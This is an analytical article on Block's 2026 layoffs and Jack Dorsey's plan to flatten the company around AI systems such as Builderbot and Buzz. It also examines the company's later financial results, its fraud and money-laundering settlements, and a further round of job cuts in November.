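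Angelo described investors as betting on AI productivity, while Malik thought they were rewarding the job cuts and did not care about the AI story. The rise in Block's share price is consistent with both explanations, because if Block could save something like $1 billion a year without losing customers, even an investor who thought AI was useless would have good reason to buy. Block had also reported strong growth in gross profit that afternoon, which makes the effect of the layoffs harder to isolate.

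Brett Horn, who covers Block for Morningstar, was less excited. He noted that management forecast materially better profit margins, but he kept his estimate of the shares' fair value at $83 and warned about the long-term effects of such a deep cut, as Estrada reported. His estimate was already well above the market price, so he evidently thought Block was undervalued before the announcement.

### What changed between November and February?

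Timing is the best argument that AI played a real part in the decision. Dorsey had known about the duplicate teams since at least 2023, and the shares had performed badly for years, yet in November 2025 Block still told investors that it would grow with roughly the workforce it had. Early in February it was preparing to cut at most 10% of its workforce, and by the end of the month it was cutting over 40%. The much better AI models that Dorsey's team tried over the holidays can explain why the planned cuts grew so much so quickly, which over-hiring from 2020 to 2022 cannot.

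AI was not the only thing that had changed. Block's shares closed at about $52 the day before the announcement, more than a fifth below the average price Block had paid to buy back its own stock in the fourth quarter. Investor pressure had probably grown too, and Dorsey told employees that a smaller company would not have to react constantly to "market pressures".

Dorsey's remarks also suggest that he was acting partly on what he expected AI to do next. He told analysts that "a big part" of wanting to make the cut now was to "get ahead of it", Payments Dive reported. This is a weaker claim than that AI was already doing the departing employees' work, and it is easier to believe, because Ahuja's figure for code per engineer supported a smaller cut than the one Block made.

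Something else had to make up the difference. Obvious candidates are surplus jobs left from the years of duplicate teams, projects that Block was willing to drop, and a bet that the tools would keep getting better. It seems likely that over-hiring made a large cut possible, that Dorsey made it all at once because of the new models, and that the prospect of higher profit made it attractive to shareholders. How many of the 4,000 jobs were cut for each reason is unknown, possibly even to Block.

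On this reading, the accusation of AI washing is too strong if it means that AI was only a pretext. Block had spent two years building and spreading its AI tools, and its executives' account of the winter is plausible. Fortune asked whether AI was a "catalyst or a cover" for job cuts, and at Block it could easily have been both. Neither the staff email nor the shareholder letter mentions over-hiring, and Dorsey acknowledged it only after a stranger on X brought it up.

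## How was the smaller, flatter company meant to work?

In the staff email, Dorsey credited "smaller and flatter teams" as well as AI tools, but he did not explain how a flat company of 6,000 people would run. He did so about five weeks later, on 31 March 2026, in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, an essay he wrote with Botha, the Sequoia partner on Block's board. They argue that large companies have layers of managers mainly to carry information. A manager finds out what the team is doing, reports it upwards and brings decisions back down. If an AI system could keep an up-to-date picture of the whole company and let anyone consult it, most of those managers would be unnecessary.

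They call this picture a "company world model". Block's employees work remotely, so most of what they do leaves a record, such as a Slack message, a code change, a document or a recorded meeting. An AI system would read these records and answer questions about them. An engineer at Cash App who wanted to know whether anyone at Square was building the same feature could ask the system instead of a manager who would ask another manager. Dorsey told Sequoia Capital's podcast that board members could also question the system, which would leave their quarterly meetings for larger decisions.

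### From the Roman army to the railways

Dorsey and Botha trace the corporate hierarchy back to the Roman army. Eight soldiers shared a tent under a leader, ten such groups formed a century, six centuries formed a cohort and ten cohorts formed a legion. They conclude that one person can manage between three and eight others, a number known as the span of control. The fewer people each manager has, the more layers a large organisation needs, and the more slowly information travels through it.

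After Napoleon's army defeated Prussia in 1806, Prussian reformers created a general staff of officers who planned and coordinated instead of fighting. Dorsey and Botha regard these officers as the first middle managers. Engineers trained at West Point later took military organisation to the American railways. There, in the mid-1850s, Daniel McCallum drew what Dorsey and Botha call the first organisation chart, for a line more than 500 miles long. Companies have since tried many variations, including the matrix, in which people belong both to a specialty such as engineering and to a business division. In Dorsey and Botha's view, none of these removed the trade-off, because people still had to relay the information.

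The history fits their argument only loosely. Two of the four Roman steps involve groups of ten, which is more than their limit of eight. A bigger problem is that these hierarchies did more than carry information. McCallum's railway was trying to stop fatal collisions. It had to know where its trains were, but it also needed someone who had the authority to hold a train at a station and would be held responsible for letting it go.

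### Three roles and fewer layers

Dorsey and Botha want everyone at Block to have one of three roles:

- Individual contributors build or run one part of the business. Dorsey includes salespeople and designers as well as engineers.
- Directly responsible individuals each own a problem that cuts across departments. One might spend 90 days on why a certain kind of merchant is leaving Square, with the authority to draw on several teams.
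- Player-coaches do the same work as the people around them and also help those people improve.

This arrangement divides a manager's job more than it abolishes it. The AI system keeps people informed, the directly responsible individuals set priorities, and the player-coaches look after the staff. Dorsey said on the podcast that employees still reported to player-coaches, but he hoped coaching would eventually become an assignment without a reporting line. He did not explain who would then decide pay and promotions or dismiss poor performers.

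The essay doesn't say how many layers Block should have, but Dorsey gave numbers on the podcast. He thought there were at most five people between him and any other employee, and he wanted to reduce this to two or three during 2026. Ideally there would be none, and all 6,000 employees would report directly to him. The table shows roughly what each structure would require if every manager had the same number of direct reports.

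| People between Dorsey and the most distant employee | People per manager | Managers, including Dorsey |
|---|---|---|
| Five (his estimate for spring 2026) | about 4 | about 1,500 |
| Three | 8 or 9 | about 700 |
| Two | about 18 | about 340 |
| None | 6,000 | 1 |

Going from five layers to three would not need much help from AI. Each manager would have eight or nine people, about the top of Dorsey and Botha's range. Companies had already been cutting middle managers for years, as Munis (2026) pointed out. Going to two layers would be much harder. A player-coach who spent half an hour a week with each of 18 people would spend nine hours on this and still have to write code or design products.

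Dorsey's count may not be exact. He also mentioned an earlier cap of "me plus four" layers. If he counted himself among the five, Block was already flatter than the first row suggests and his target was more extreme. He admitted that 6,000 direct reports "feels somewhat ridiculous" by the standards of the old structure, but thought it would be much more manageable if most work went through the AI system.

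### The four things Block would build

Dorsey's February shareholder letter listed four things for Block to focus on, and the essay explains how they fit together. Capabilities are basic financial services such as lending, card payments and payroll, with no screens of their own. Interfaces are the products customers see, such as Square and Cash App. An "intelligence layer" between them decides what to offer each customer. The world model has one side for Block's own operations and another for its customers.

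One of Dorsey and Botha's examples is a restaurant that is about to run short of cash. Suppose it normally takes $40,000 a month but only $30,000 in January, when it still has to pay $36,000 for wages, rent and food. The system would work roughly like this:

1. The customer side of the world model has the restaurant's Square sales from earlier years. It predicts the January dip and detects in December that cash is already getting tight.
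2. The intelligence layer puts together an offer, in this case a loan of $6,000 with smaller repayments until sales recover in spring.
3. The lending capability provides the money and the payments capability collects the repayments. The teams that run these services have targets for reliability and for compliance with the law.
4. The offer appears on the restaurant's Square dashboard before the owner has started looking for a loan.

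The company model matters most when Block lacks something a customer needs. The restaurant might need a loan that pauses while its kitchen is closed for repairs, and Block might have no way to pause repayments. The system would record the failed attempt as something to build. A directly responsible individual could then use the company model to find out who works on lending and put a team together. Dorsey and Botha want failures like this to guide what Block builds, replacing the plans that product managers now base on their own guesses about what customers want.

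Parts of this are not new. Any lender with last year's sales figures can predict a seasonal dip, and Square was lending to its sellers long before 2026. The new part is letting software combine services for one customer without anyone designing the combination. This would be valuable if it worked, because Block serves millions of small businesses and can't give each one a financial adviser.

Block's data on a customer can be incomplete, even if money is "the most honest signal in the world", as Dorsey and Botha call it. Block knows what the restaurant sells through Square, but it may not know about savings at another bank or a catering contract paid by cheque. A fall in card sales could mean that the owner has moved some tills to a competitor. Block also earns money from loans, so a loan offer that arrives just as cash runs short is a sales pitch as well as a service, and the restaurant might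 do better to order less food. The essay does not discuss how the system would choose between advice that helps the customer and an offer that earns Block a fee.

Block was already using part of this by the spring. Managerbot, an assistant for Square sellers, warns them about problems such as rising food costs. Block told shareholders in May that over a million sellers had access to it, and that prompts from the software started about 70% of conversations with Managerbot and Moneybot, the Cash App assistant. Sellers were 33% more likely to return to Managerbot after a session that started with one of its insights. That is encouraging, but sellers who respond to prompts may be keener users anyway. The most active sellers were mainly editing their catalogues and creating marketing campaigns, which is very different from receiving a tailored loan they had not asked for.

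By August, Dorsey was putting more emphasis on capabilities. He told investors that AI was making all software easier to build, and that the harder part was knowing what to build and owning the services behind it (Block, 2026). This makes sense for a company that gives away its own AI agent, goose, because competitors can download the agent in minutes but don't get a bank or Cash App's network of users with it.

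### Builderbot

People in a flat company also need a way to change each other's systems without going through several managers. At Block, a Cash App engineer who needed a change in a Square service would normally have had to ask the team that ran it and wait. Builderbot, which Block was using by April and described publicly in June, lets the engineer make the change directly.

According to Block (2026), an employee tags Builderbot in a Slack conversation and describes what is needed, such as a bug fix or a new feature. Builderbot then coordinates several AI agents, which find the relevant code, plan the change, write it, submit it for review and revise it if the automatic tests fail. Colleagues can watch and redirect the work in the same conversation. Builderbot can also pick up requests from the systems where teams list their tasks. It is built on Goose. Block found that most coding tools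 worked well only within a single collection of code, while its own code spans hundreds of services and hundreds of millions of lines.

In June Builderbot was completing about 1,500 code changes a week, or about 15% of all changes to Block's production code. Block's May shareholder letter had given the same 15% for early April, and the same 200,000 operations a day, so either Builderbot's share had levelled off or the company was repeating old numbers. The share is also a poor measure of how much engineering work Builderbot does, because a change can be anything from one corrected line to a whole new feature. Brad Axen, by then Block's head of AI capabilities, said Builderbot handled the repetitive work on a list of features that Square sellers had been waiting for, while engineers made the decisions that shaped the product.

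Builderbot and other AI tools also reviewed more than 90% of proposed changes to production code in the first two weeks of April. For the 15% of changes that Builderbot wrote almost by itself, people stepped in only to decide whether to release them. At 1,500 changes a week, they have about 300 to approve every working day. Their approval is a real check if they read each change carefully, but if they mostly rely on the AI review, similar models may be writing and approving the same mistakes.

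Block says Builderbot works only on code and system settings and has no access to customer data. That reduces the privacy risk, but it would not protect the restaurant from a faulty change to the program that calculates its loan repayments.

### Buzz and AI agents as colleagues

AI at first made coordination harder at Block. "Agents made individual work faster and teamwork slower," one of its engineers wrote in *Buzz!*, a post about the workspace the company built in response. Employees worked alone with an agent, copied its output into Slack and pasted their colleagues' replies back to the agent. The slowdown is awkward for Dorsey and Botha, whose plan depends on AI taking over coordination, though it also explains why Block thought it needed a new tool.

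Block released Buzz as open source on 21 July 2026. It has channels and direct messages like an ordinary chat program, and can also store code. AI agents are members with their own accounts and permissions, and can post messages, review code and start automated tasks. Teams can use agents built on Anthropic's or OpenAI's tools as well as goose. According to PYMNTS's *Dorsey’s Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees* (2026), Dorsey said Block built Buzz to reduce its own reliance on Slack and on GitHub, where many companies keep their code.

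The most important difference from earlier tools is how Buzz identifies agents. Companies often let an agent use an employee's login, so the records show the employee doing whatever the agent did. In Buzz, each agent signs its actions with a private cryptographic key, which is a secret number, and others can verify the signature with a matching public key. The agent's owner signs a separate authorisation that limits what the agent may do. The log therefore shows which agent acted and who authorised it. If someone steals an agent's key, the company can cancel that agent without replacing the owner's identity.

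The same engineer described using one advanced agent to keep track of the whole project and assign tasks to a group of cheaper, faster agents, which did research, wrote code and tested it. This arrangement looks a lot like a manager with a team. It suggests that some agents still need another agent to coordinate them, even though they may be able to pass information along much faster than people.

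Block uses Buzz itself. The engineer said it was easier and faster than any other coordination tool or process the company had tried, but also that it was very early and had rough edges. SiliconANGLE's *Block launches Buzz, an open-source workspace for humans and AI agents* (2026) reported that Block had published no figures for use outside the company, and that approval gates, which can make an automated workflow wait for permission before it continues, were unfinished at launch. A lender would probably want these gates before it let agents do anything important.

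In November Block began offering its internal tools to other businesses under the name Builderlab. *Block Builderlab Launch Event 2026* (Faye, 2026) reported that Block planned to give the software away and charge for a hosted version. Block therefore has a commercial reason to tell other companies that its way of working succeeds.

At a Fortune conference on 13 October, Ahuja extended the idea of agents as colleagues, predicting that a company's organisation chart "will have not only units, but agents". She said she had already heard of a couple of companies doing this. Agents would need context and goals, she said, and people would have to develop them over time, much as they do with employees. Rogelberg (2026), in *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending*, reported the remarks as a forecast about companies in general, and Ahuja did not say that Block's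 own chart listed agents. Her prediction is somewhat at odds with Dorsey's plan to replace the pyramid with a circle that has AI in the centre and people around the edge, because it keeps the organisation chart and requires someone to supervise the agents.

### Can a company of 6,000 be flat?

Other companies have tried to manage without a hierarchy, and Dorsey and Botha admit that the results were poor. Spotify organised its staff into small mixed teams but moved back towards ordinary management as it grew. Zappos, an online shoe shop, abolished management titles and lost many employees. Valve, which makes video games, had no formal hierarchy, but its model was hard to extend beyond a few hundred people. Dorsey and Botha think these companies failed because they had no technology that could coordinate the work.

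Brian Halligan, the podcast's host and a co-founder of the software company HubSpot, told them he had abolished organisation charts and titles there about four years after starting the company. "Everyone lost their mind," he said, and he brought both back after nine months. Halligan thought he had lacked an intelligent system to help with decisions.

That may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't fit the details very well. HubSpot's employees disliked the idea itself, and the departures from Zappos suggest that many people there did too. People may object to a flat company because they can't see how to get promoted, or because they don't know who will settle an argument between two teams. Better information would not solve either problem. Block's history also shows that removing titles is not enough. Dorsey replaced them with "lead" about a year after founding Square and has kept the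 practice since, but the company still ended up with too many layers and duplicate teams.

The argument is most promising on delays. If an engineer waits three days for an answer to pass through four managers, a system that answers in a minute is an improvement, and the company will need fewer managers to carry messages. Torniai, in *Intelligence Over Hierarchy*, called Dorsey's plan the most serious rethinking of corporate structure he had read in years, but thought it had important blind spots.

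One danger is that the company model will rely too heavily on what employees write. Botha hopes that it will provide "ground truth" and reduce office politics, and Dorsey complained that executives now depend on people telling them things. But the model would also depend on what people tell each other, in messages and documents. An employee who knows that an AI system reads every project update, and that the chief executive can question it, has good reason to make the project sound healthy. Employees may also move their frankest conversations to private phone calls, which leave no record. A good manager can sometimes tell that a team is in trouble because nobody will talk about it.

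The design could also concentrate power. Neither Dorsey nor Botha expects AI to make most decisions. Botha said the management team, or "inner core", would set the goals, such as growth or gross profit per employee, and that people at the edges would correct the system. In an ordinary company, some of that correction comes from middle managers with enough standing to tell the chief executive that a plan won't work. If everyone has the same information but only a small group sets the goals, an engineer who disagrees may find it harder to be heard.

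There is much less evidence that Block is using the company model than that it is using Builderbot or Buzz. In the essay, Dorsey and Botha describe Block as "in the early stages" and expect parts of the new structure to break before they work. According to Longport's unofficial summary of the August earnings call, *Block (Trans): Guidance raised, but Q4 growth eases to mid-teens*, Block's executives claimed "more unified context and memory across the company" and gave Buzz as an example. This suggests that agents can draw on more shared information than before, but it does not show that employees can ask one system what the whole company is doing, or that anyone has stopped needing a manager as a result.

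Dorsey did report one change that had already happened. Two months before the podcast, people brought slides or documents to his meetings, and now they all brought working prototypes, which they could alter during the discussion. This probably makes decisions faster, but it requires only good coding tools, so a company with a traditional hierarchy could do the same.

### Who is responsible when an agent is wrong?

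Suppose the restaurant accepts the loan, has an even worse winter than the system predicted and can't repay. The owner complains that Block should never have offered it. The engineers who run the lending service can answer that it worked as designed. The people who built the intelligence layer did not choose this loan. A directly responsible individual may have been assigned the problem of merchants' cash flow, but only for 90 days, and could be working on something else by the time the complaint arrives.

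Responsibility for a lending mistake is clearer outside the company. Block offers its loans through its own bank, Square Financial Services, or through partner banks. A regulator would presumably start with the bank that made the loan, and the bank is unlikely to escape responsibility by blaming software it chose to use. Inside the company, Block still has to decide which employee should have caught the mistake and who has the authority to stop the system from repeating it.

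Dorsey said ownership and accountability would remain human skills, and he assigned them to the directly responsible individuals. He and Botha also want people to make ethical decisions and to handle situations that are new or where a mistake could be disastrous. Such cases are hard to recognise in time. An error on a $6,000 loan to one restaurant matters little to Block, but if the system makes the same error with 50,000 restaurants, $300 million is at risk. If the software also selects which cases go to a person, nobody may review the errors it misses.

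Buzz would help with part of this. If an agent changed the rules for restaurant loans, a signed record could show which agent did it and who had authorised it. That is much better than a log in which the agent appears under an employee's name. Before building Buzz, Block's engineers had asked colleagues whose login a shared agent should use, and one of the engineers wrote that everyone had suggested someone else's. However, the record can't show whether the employee understood what the agent was going to do, and Buzz is a workspace for staff, not the system that approves loans.

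Block could solve much of the problem by giving each type of automated decision a permanent owner who has the power to switch off the automation and enough time to check samples of its decisions. But these owners would be rather like the permanent middle managers that Dorsey and Botha want to do without. Block's leaders were more cautious about regulated work in February than the essay suggests, since they left the compliance team almost untouched.

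## What happened at Block after the cut?

By November 2026 Block was on course to beat the forecast it gave on the day of the February cut. It had also set aside $764 million to settle a money-laundering case, and it was dismissing people again.

Block published its first results since the cut on 7 May, in a letter to shareholders. It reported first-quarter gross profit of $2.91 billion, up 27% from a year earlier, and adjusted operating income of $728 million, up 56%. Dorsey repeated his February claim that a much smaller team could do more and do it better. But Block made the cut almost two months into the quarter, so most of these results came from the period before it.

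The second quarter was a fairer test. In May, Block forecast gross profit of $3.04 billion and adjusted operating income of $740 million for the quarter. The actual figures were $3.17 billion and $864 million, according to Basis Desk's *Block Reserves $764M for Planned DOJ Bank Secrecy Act Deal* (2026). In the third quarter, gross profit rose 22% to $3.24 billion and adjusted operating income 92% to $923 million, according to Radar Digital's *Block expects to pay US$ 764 million in DOJ agreement* (2026).

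Block raised its forecasts for the whole year as the results came in.

| Forecast for 2026 | February | May | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | $12.20 billion | $12.33 billion | $12.63 billion |
| Adjusted operating income | $3.20 billion | $3.34 billion | about $3.52 billion |
| Adjusted earnings per share | $3.66 | $3.85 | $4.15 |

The November figure for 2026 adjusted operating income, about $3.52 billion, is calculated from Block's target for 2027. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) reported that Block was aiming for 30% growth in 2027, to $4.58 billion. The 2026 figure is 10% more than Block forecast in February, while the gross profit forecast had risen by 3.5%.

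Gross profit of $12.63 billion in 2026 would be about $2.1 million for each of 6,000 employees, above Dorsey's target of $2 million. But growth was slowing. To reach $12.63 billion, Block needs about $3.31 billion in the fourth quarter, 15% more than a year earlier. One reason for the slowdown is that Cash App's lending was already growing very fast in late 2025, so the fourth quarter is compared with a higher base.

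### How much of the extra profit came from the cut?

Block's running costs are its gross profit minus its adjusted operating income. They include losses on bad loans but not severance or legal settlements. The table compares each quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2025.

| Quarter of 2026 | Rise in gross profit | Rise in costs | Rise in adjusted operating income |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $619 million | $357 million | $262 million |
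| Second | $633 million | $319 million | $314 million |
| Third | $578 million | $135 million | $443 million |

Gross profit rose by a similar amount each time, but in the third quarter costs had almost stopped rising. This fits Block's expectation in February that the smaller workforce would have its full effect on profit in the second half of the year.

Block put the savings from the February cut at $800 million to $900 million a year, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*. That is $200 million to $225 million a quarter, or about half of the $443 million rise in third-quarter adjusted operating income. Without the savings, that income would still have risen nearly 50% instead of 92%, from $480 million to roughly $710 million. 24/7 Wall St. credited the rise almost entirely to Cash App's lending, which leaves out the savings from paying fewer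 people.

Growth accounts for only part of the other half. Block held a $68.1 million party in September 2025, which made that year's third quarter look worse. The company excluded only $21 million of legal, restructuring and similar charges that quarter, so it did not treat the party as an exceptional item. Unless Block held another party on that scale in 2026, about 15% of the third-quarter improvement came from not having one. That leaves $150 million to $175 million from growth, after subtracting the costs it added.

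This split is approximate. The savings figure is Block's own estimate, and it may or may not subtract what Block then spent on new salespeople, AI engineers and computing. Earlier layoffs had also lowered the wage bill between the autumn of 2025 and February. Some of the growth is due to Dorsey's plan if AI helped the remaining staff improve the lending products, and some of the savings will be temporary if the cut did damage that customers have not noticed yet.

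The cut can explain much less of the first-quarter rise in profit. One month of savings at Block's own rate is about $70 million, and the rise was $262 million. Block was therefore already becoming more profitable quickly before the smaller workforce had much effect. This supports Dorsey's statement that the company was not in trouble, but it also makes the strong results reported in May poor evidence that the cut had worked.

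### Where the growth came from

Cash App accounted for about 75% of the increase in Block's gross profit in the third quarter. In March it had 59 million monthly users, only 4% more than a year earlier, but it was lending them far more. Loans through Cash App and Afterpay grew by 82% in the first quarter, to $17.6 billion, and the short-term Borrow loans included in that total grew by 175%. By the third quarter, lending growth had slowed to 40%, with $19 billion of new loans.

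More loans bring more losses, and gross profit does not include them. Block's losses from loans, fraud and disputed payments rose by 195% in the first quarter and by 66% in the third. In both quarters, these losses grew faster than lending.

These losses came to $1.34 billion in 2025, or about $335 million in an average quarter. If the third quarter of 2025 was average, a 66% rise would have added about $220 million. Gross profit after losses would then have grown by about 15% rather than 22%. The extra losses would also exceed the whole $135 million rise in costs, so Block's other costs combined must have fallen. The savings from the layoff should appear in those other costs. This estimate is rough, because losses were probably rising during 2025 and the third-quarter figure may have been above $335 million.

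Block told shareholders in May that the losses were as expected. It was losing 3.16% on Borrow customers in their first six months, 3.01% on those in their next six and 2.67% on those who had borrowed for more than a year. A company that adds many new borrowers will therefore lose more per dollar lent for a while, even if it chooses borrowers as well as before. But the gap between new and old customers is too small to explain why losses nearly tripled while lending rose by 82%. The rest of the increase may come from the shift towards Borrow, if those loans go bad more often than instalment purchases do. Growth in losses slowed during the year, as Block had also predicted.

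Block was testing a smaller workforce and a much larger loan book in the same year. None of this suggests that it lost control of its lending after dismissing two fifths of its staff, but if unemployment rose and borrowers stopped paying, the company would have to manage the missed payments on more loans with fewer people.

Square grew more slowly than Cash App, but its gross profit growth rose from 9% in the first quarter to 13% in the second and 14% in the third. The cut is unlikely to be the reason. Block credited the rise in Square's payments to its 2025 spending on sales and marketing, and it had told investors to expect better growth in the second half, once some unusual items from the previous year dropped out of the comparison.

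More than 140 independent sales firms were also signing up sellers for Square, and in the first quarter they brought in over three times as many sellers as in the quarter before. Block's headcount doesn't include these firms' staff, so the sellers they sign up make Block look more productive per employee.

### Code changes and incidents

Dorsey wrote in May that production code changes per engineer had risen to more than 2.5 times their January level by mid-April. In February, Ahuja had reported a rise of just over 40% since September.

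Block measures output per engineer, and most of the people who left did so between January and April, so total output would have grown much less than output per engineer. Suppose 100 engineers released 100 changes a week in January. If 60 of them remained in April and worked at 2.5 times the January rate, they would release 150 changes a week, an increase of 50%. If only 50 remained, which is possible because Jennings said product development took larger cuts than some other departments, they would release 125, an increase of 25%.

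Builderbot was making 15% of the changes almost by itself. Without those, the remaining engineers would be releasing between 106 and 128 changes a week in this example. About half the engineers would still be releasing at least as many changes as the whole department did in January. That is better evidence for Dorsey's argument than anything he or Ahuja offered in February.

But a count of changes has the same weaknesses as Ahuja's February figure. It doesn't measure the size of the changes, and it rises automatically if the engineers who left had released the fewest.

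Block reported that the rate of incidents following a change to production code was over 70% lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and over 40% lower than in the fourth quarter of 2025. Dorsey credited both the company's AI investments and "our broader focus on reliability".

An incident rate is the number of problems per change, so it can fall because there are fewer problems or more changes. If an AI agent splits one risky change into five small ones, the rate falls by 80% even if the same fault gets through. For the total number of incidents to stay level after a 70% fall in the rate, Block would have had to release over three times as many changes as a year before. It probably did not release that many over the whole quarter, so the number of incidents is likely to have fallen too. However, the published rate does not measure how serious the incidents were, and one outage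 that stops card payments for an afternoon is worse than 50 faults in a settings page.

The figure is also limited as evidence about the cut because Block still had its old workforce for nearly two of the quarter's three months. The fall from 2025 therefore mainly shows that a company of 10,000 people had become more careful or better equipped. Dorsey added that the rate had kept improving in the two months after the cut, the period that matters, but he gave no number.

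In June, AI agents helped write or review nearly all of Block's production code, according to Basis Desk. Weber had already said in November 2025 that AI helped write more than 90% of submissions, so this measure had little room to rise.

#### Did customers get more?

Dorsey promised in February that Block would release products faster, and in August he said that it was doing so despite the cut (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). Between April and the summer, Block introduced Cash App accounts for children aged 6 to 12, instalment loans for payments between friends, a credit score that customers can see, and Cash App Tags, small devices that turn an object into a means of payment. Judging whether Block had sped up would require a similar list for an earlier period, and some of these products had probably been in development well before February.

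It is also early to tell how much customers want them. Moneybot, the Cash App assistant, passed a million weekly accounts in the second quarter, a respectable start for a new feature, but fewer than 2% of Cash App's 59 million monthly users were using it in a given week. Block also reported that Neighborhoods, which connects Square sellers with local Cash App users, added more sellers in April than in its entire previous history, but Block began enrolling sellers automatically that month.

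### Staff who stayed and staff who joined

In March, soon after 4,000 employees left Block, Ahuja told Fortune (2026) that those who stayed would have extra work but would also get powerful tools, retraining, and rewards and recognition. She said this would leave them better placed "whether at Block or elsewhere".

Block said all of its employees were using AI tools for work by early April, up from a little over 75% in November 2025. Some of the increase must reflect a change in habits, but employees who did not use the tools may also have been more likely to lose their jobs.

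Block's costs give some idea of where it shrank. Excluding exceptional items, the company spent 9% less on product development in the first quarter than a year earlier. It paid fewer people, but higher bills for software and cloud computing offset part of the saving. General and administrative spending fell 4%. Spending on sales and marketing rose 22%, and Block expected to increase it again in the second quarter.

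Block also hired during the first quarter, enlarging its field sales team in the United States and abroad, as Ahuja had said it would. Block had mostly spared that department, so the hiring does not show that the company was replacing people it had dismissed by mistake. Dorsey did admit on Sequoia's podcast that there had been mistakes, but the May letter does not explain how Block dealt with them, and the cost figures are too broad to show whether a few dozen people came back.

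### Fraud and money laundering

In July, Block agreed to pay $45 million to settle claims by 46 states that it had mishandled fraud on Cash App. *Jack Dorsey’s Block settles Cash App fraud claims with 46 states* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Block had allegedly told customers that Cash App was as secure as a traditional bank and that federal deposit insurance covered their balances. In fact, the insurance would pay only if one of Block's partner banks failed, not if a thief emptied a customer's account. Regulators also said that Block often failed to investigate when customers reported unauthorised payments.

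The states complained that customers had no hotline for reporting scams (Asbury, 2026, *Block mobile payment service, which owns Cash App, agrees to pay NYS*). In the settlement, Block agreed to improve its fraud prevention and customer support (Williams, 2026, *Cash App owner Block to pay $45M to settle fraud protection claims*).

In October Block reached an agreement in principle with the Department of Justice in a much larger federal case. The department accused Block of failing to maintain the effective anti-money-laundering programme that the Bank Secrecy Act requires. Law360's *Block Seeks $764M Deal To End DOJ Cash App Fraud Probe* described the investigation as one into claims that Block had ignored fraud on Cash App.

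Radar Digital set out the terms from Block's quarterly filing:

- The gross amount is about $964 million. Credits for earlier settlements with regulators reduce what Block would pay to about $764 million.
- Prosecutors would hold the charge for three years. If Block met its obligations during that time, they would ask for the charge to be dismissed.
- If Block broke the agreement, they could go ahead with the case.

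The deal still needed a final text and court approval, and Block warned that it could lose more than the $764 million it had set aside.

Investigations like these take a long time, so the conduct in both cases almost certainly dates from years when Block had far more employees, and the February cut should not be blamed for either. If anything, the cases show that a workforce of up to 13,000 did not guarantee that Block would catch criminals or answer customers who had lost money. Jennings's decision to leave the compliance team alone in February therefore looks sensible.

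The cases matter for judging the results. Block's settlement with the Department of Justice would use up nearly a year's savings from the February cut. Adjusted operating income excludes severance and legal charges such as this settlement, both of which were unusually large in 2026. In the first half of the year it rose 57%, to $1.59 billion, while operating income without the adjustments fell by two thirds, from $813 million to $275 million. Block had another $435 million of legal, restructuring and similar charges in the third quarter, most of them legal.

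Such charges can reasonably be set aside when judging whether the smaller company works, since a fine for old conduct is not a cost of running the business today. But Block has made several large settlements in a few years and cannot treat them all as bad luck. For the next three years, it would also have to satisfy the Department of Justice with a much smaller staff.

### The November cuts

On 3 November Block reported a 92% rise in adjusted operating income. The next day it told another group of employees that it was cutting their jobs. Business Insider saw the message and an internal Q&A, and Baller Alert retold its reporting. Block declined to comment, and the number of people affected is not public.

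The cuts affected people working on both Cash App and Square. In the notice, Block named the Customer Operations, Risk Operations, and Learning and Content Operations departments. There would be fewer jobs, and some remaining employees would get new duties or a different manager. Block also mentioned "using better tools to handle routine tasks" so that employees could concentrate on more complex work, but it did not use the term AI. As in February, some people would leave with a package and others would go through a consultation.

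The explanation is quite believable for customer operations. Block had its best evidence that AI was doing the work in customer support, where 75% of interactions were automated by March. If that share kept rising, Block would have needed fewer people to answer the rest. The claim in the notice is also more modest than those in Dorsey's letters, because it concerns routine tasks in particular departments rather than a new way of running a company.

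The cuts to risk operations are more worrying. Risk staff at a payments company usually review transactions and accounts that software has flagged as suspicious. Software can also clear many of the false alarms, which leaves staff more time for serious cases. But Block had promised 46 states in July that it would improve fraud prevention and customer support, and in October it had agreed in principle to settle a case about money laundering. Within weeks of the October agreement, it was cutting jobs in the departments that seem to have the most to do with both. The tools may be better than the people they replace, but Block has not published anything that would let customers or regulators check.

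#### Was the severance worse?

American employees would get at least seven weeks' pay, down from 20 in February, plus a week for each year of service, as before. They would also get three months of health premiums, down from six, and the same $5,000.

The difference in pay may be smaller than it looks, because people who signed a separation agreement in November could also be paid for 90 days, or almost 13 weeks, without working. If that was on top of the seven weeks, the total was about 20 weeks, much the same as the February severance. Dorsey's February email mentioned no such period, but some employees may have had a notice period too, since Block included notice pay in its cost estimate. Only the health cover, which was shorter, was clearly less generous in November.

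Dorsey told Wired that he had cut jobs from a position of strength so that Block could afford good terms. Block was even stronger in November, at least by its preferred measure of profit, but it offered less health cover.

#### What became of the single cut?

Dorsey wrote that he chose one large reduction because repeated rounds destroy morale, focus and trust. Block considers the February restructuring complete as of the second quarter, so the November cuts were a new round. In early February, The Block's *Jack Dorsey's Block looking to cut up to 10% of workforce* called the performance-review layoffs the company's third significant reduction in about two years. The cut announced in Dorsey's letter was the fourth, and there had also been smaller ones at TIDAL and TBD.

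How badly the November cuts reflect on Dorsey depends on how many people Block dismissed, and that number is missing. If it was 50, this was the sort of adjustment large companies regularly make, and he never promised there would be none. Dismissing 500 would mean cutting about one employee in twelve, eight months after he told the remaining staff why it was better to do everything at once. The difference may not matter much to the employees affected, and those in customer operations who kept their jobs in February now have reason to wonder about next year.

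Dorsey's forecast about AI conflicted from the start with his promise of stability after a single cut. He justified the cut by saying that AI tools were improving faster every week. In February he and his colleagues worked out the smallest company that could do the job with the tools available then, plus some allowance for progress. If the tools kept improving, the same calculation would give a smaller number in November, and a smaller one again the year after. A company that sets its headcount this way will keep cutting unless it finds new work for the people whose tasks disappear. The reference to "better tools" in the November notice suggests that this is happening at Block.

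Dorsey could still defend the February cut, though with a weaker argument than the one he gave his staff. He could say, perhaps correctly, that two rounds of layoffs are better than ten, and that without the cut Block would have spent the whole year dismissing people a few hundred at a time.

### The people dismissed in February

American employees with less than a year at Block got 20 weeks' severance, enough to replace their pay until about mid-July. The six months of health cover would have lasted until about the end of August. Anyone still looking for work in the autumn was living on savings, a partner's income or another job.

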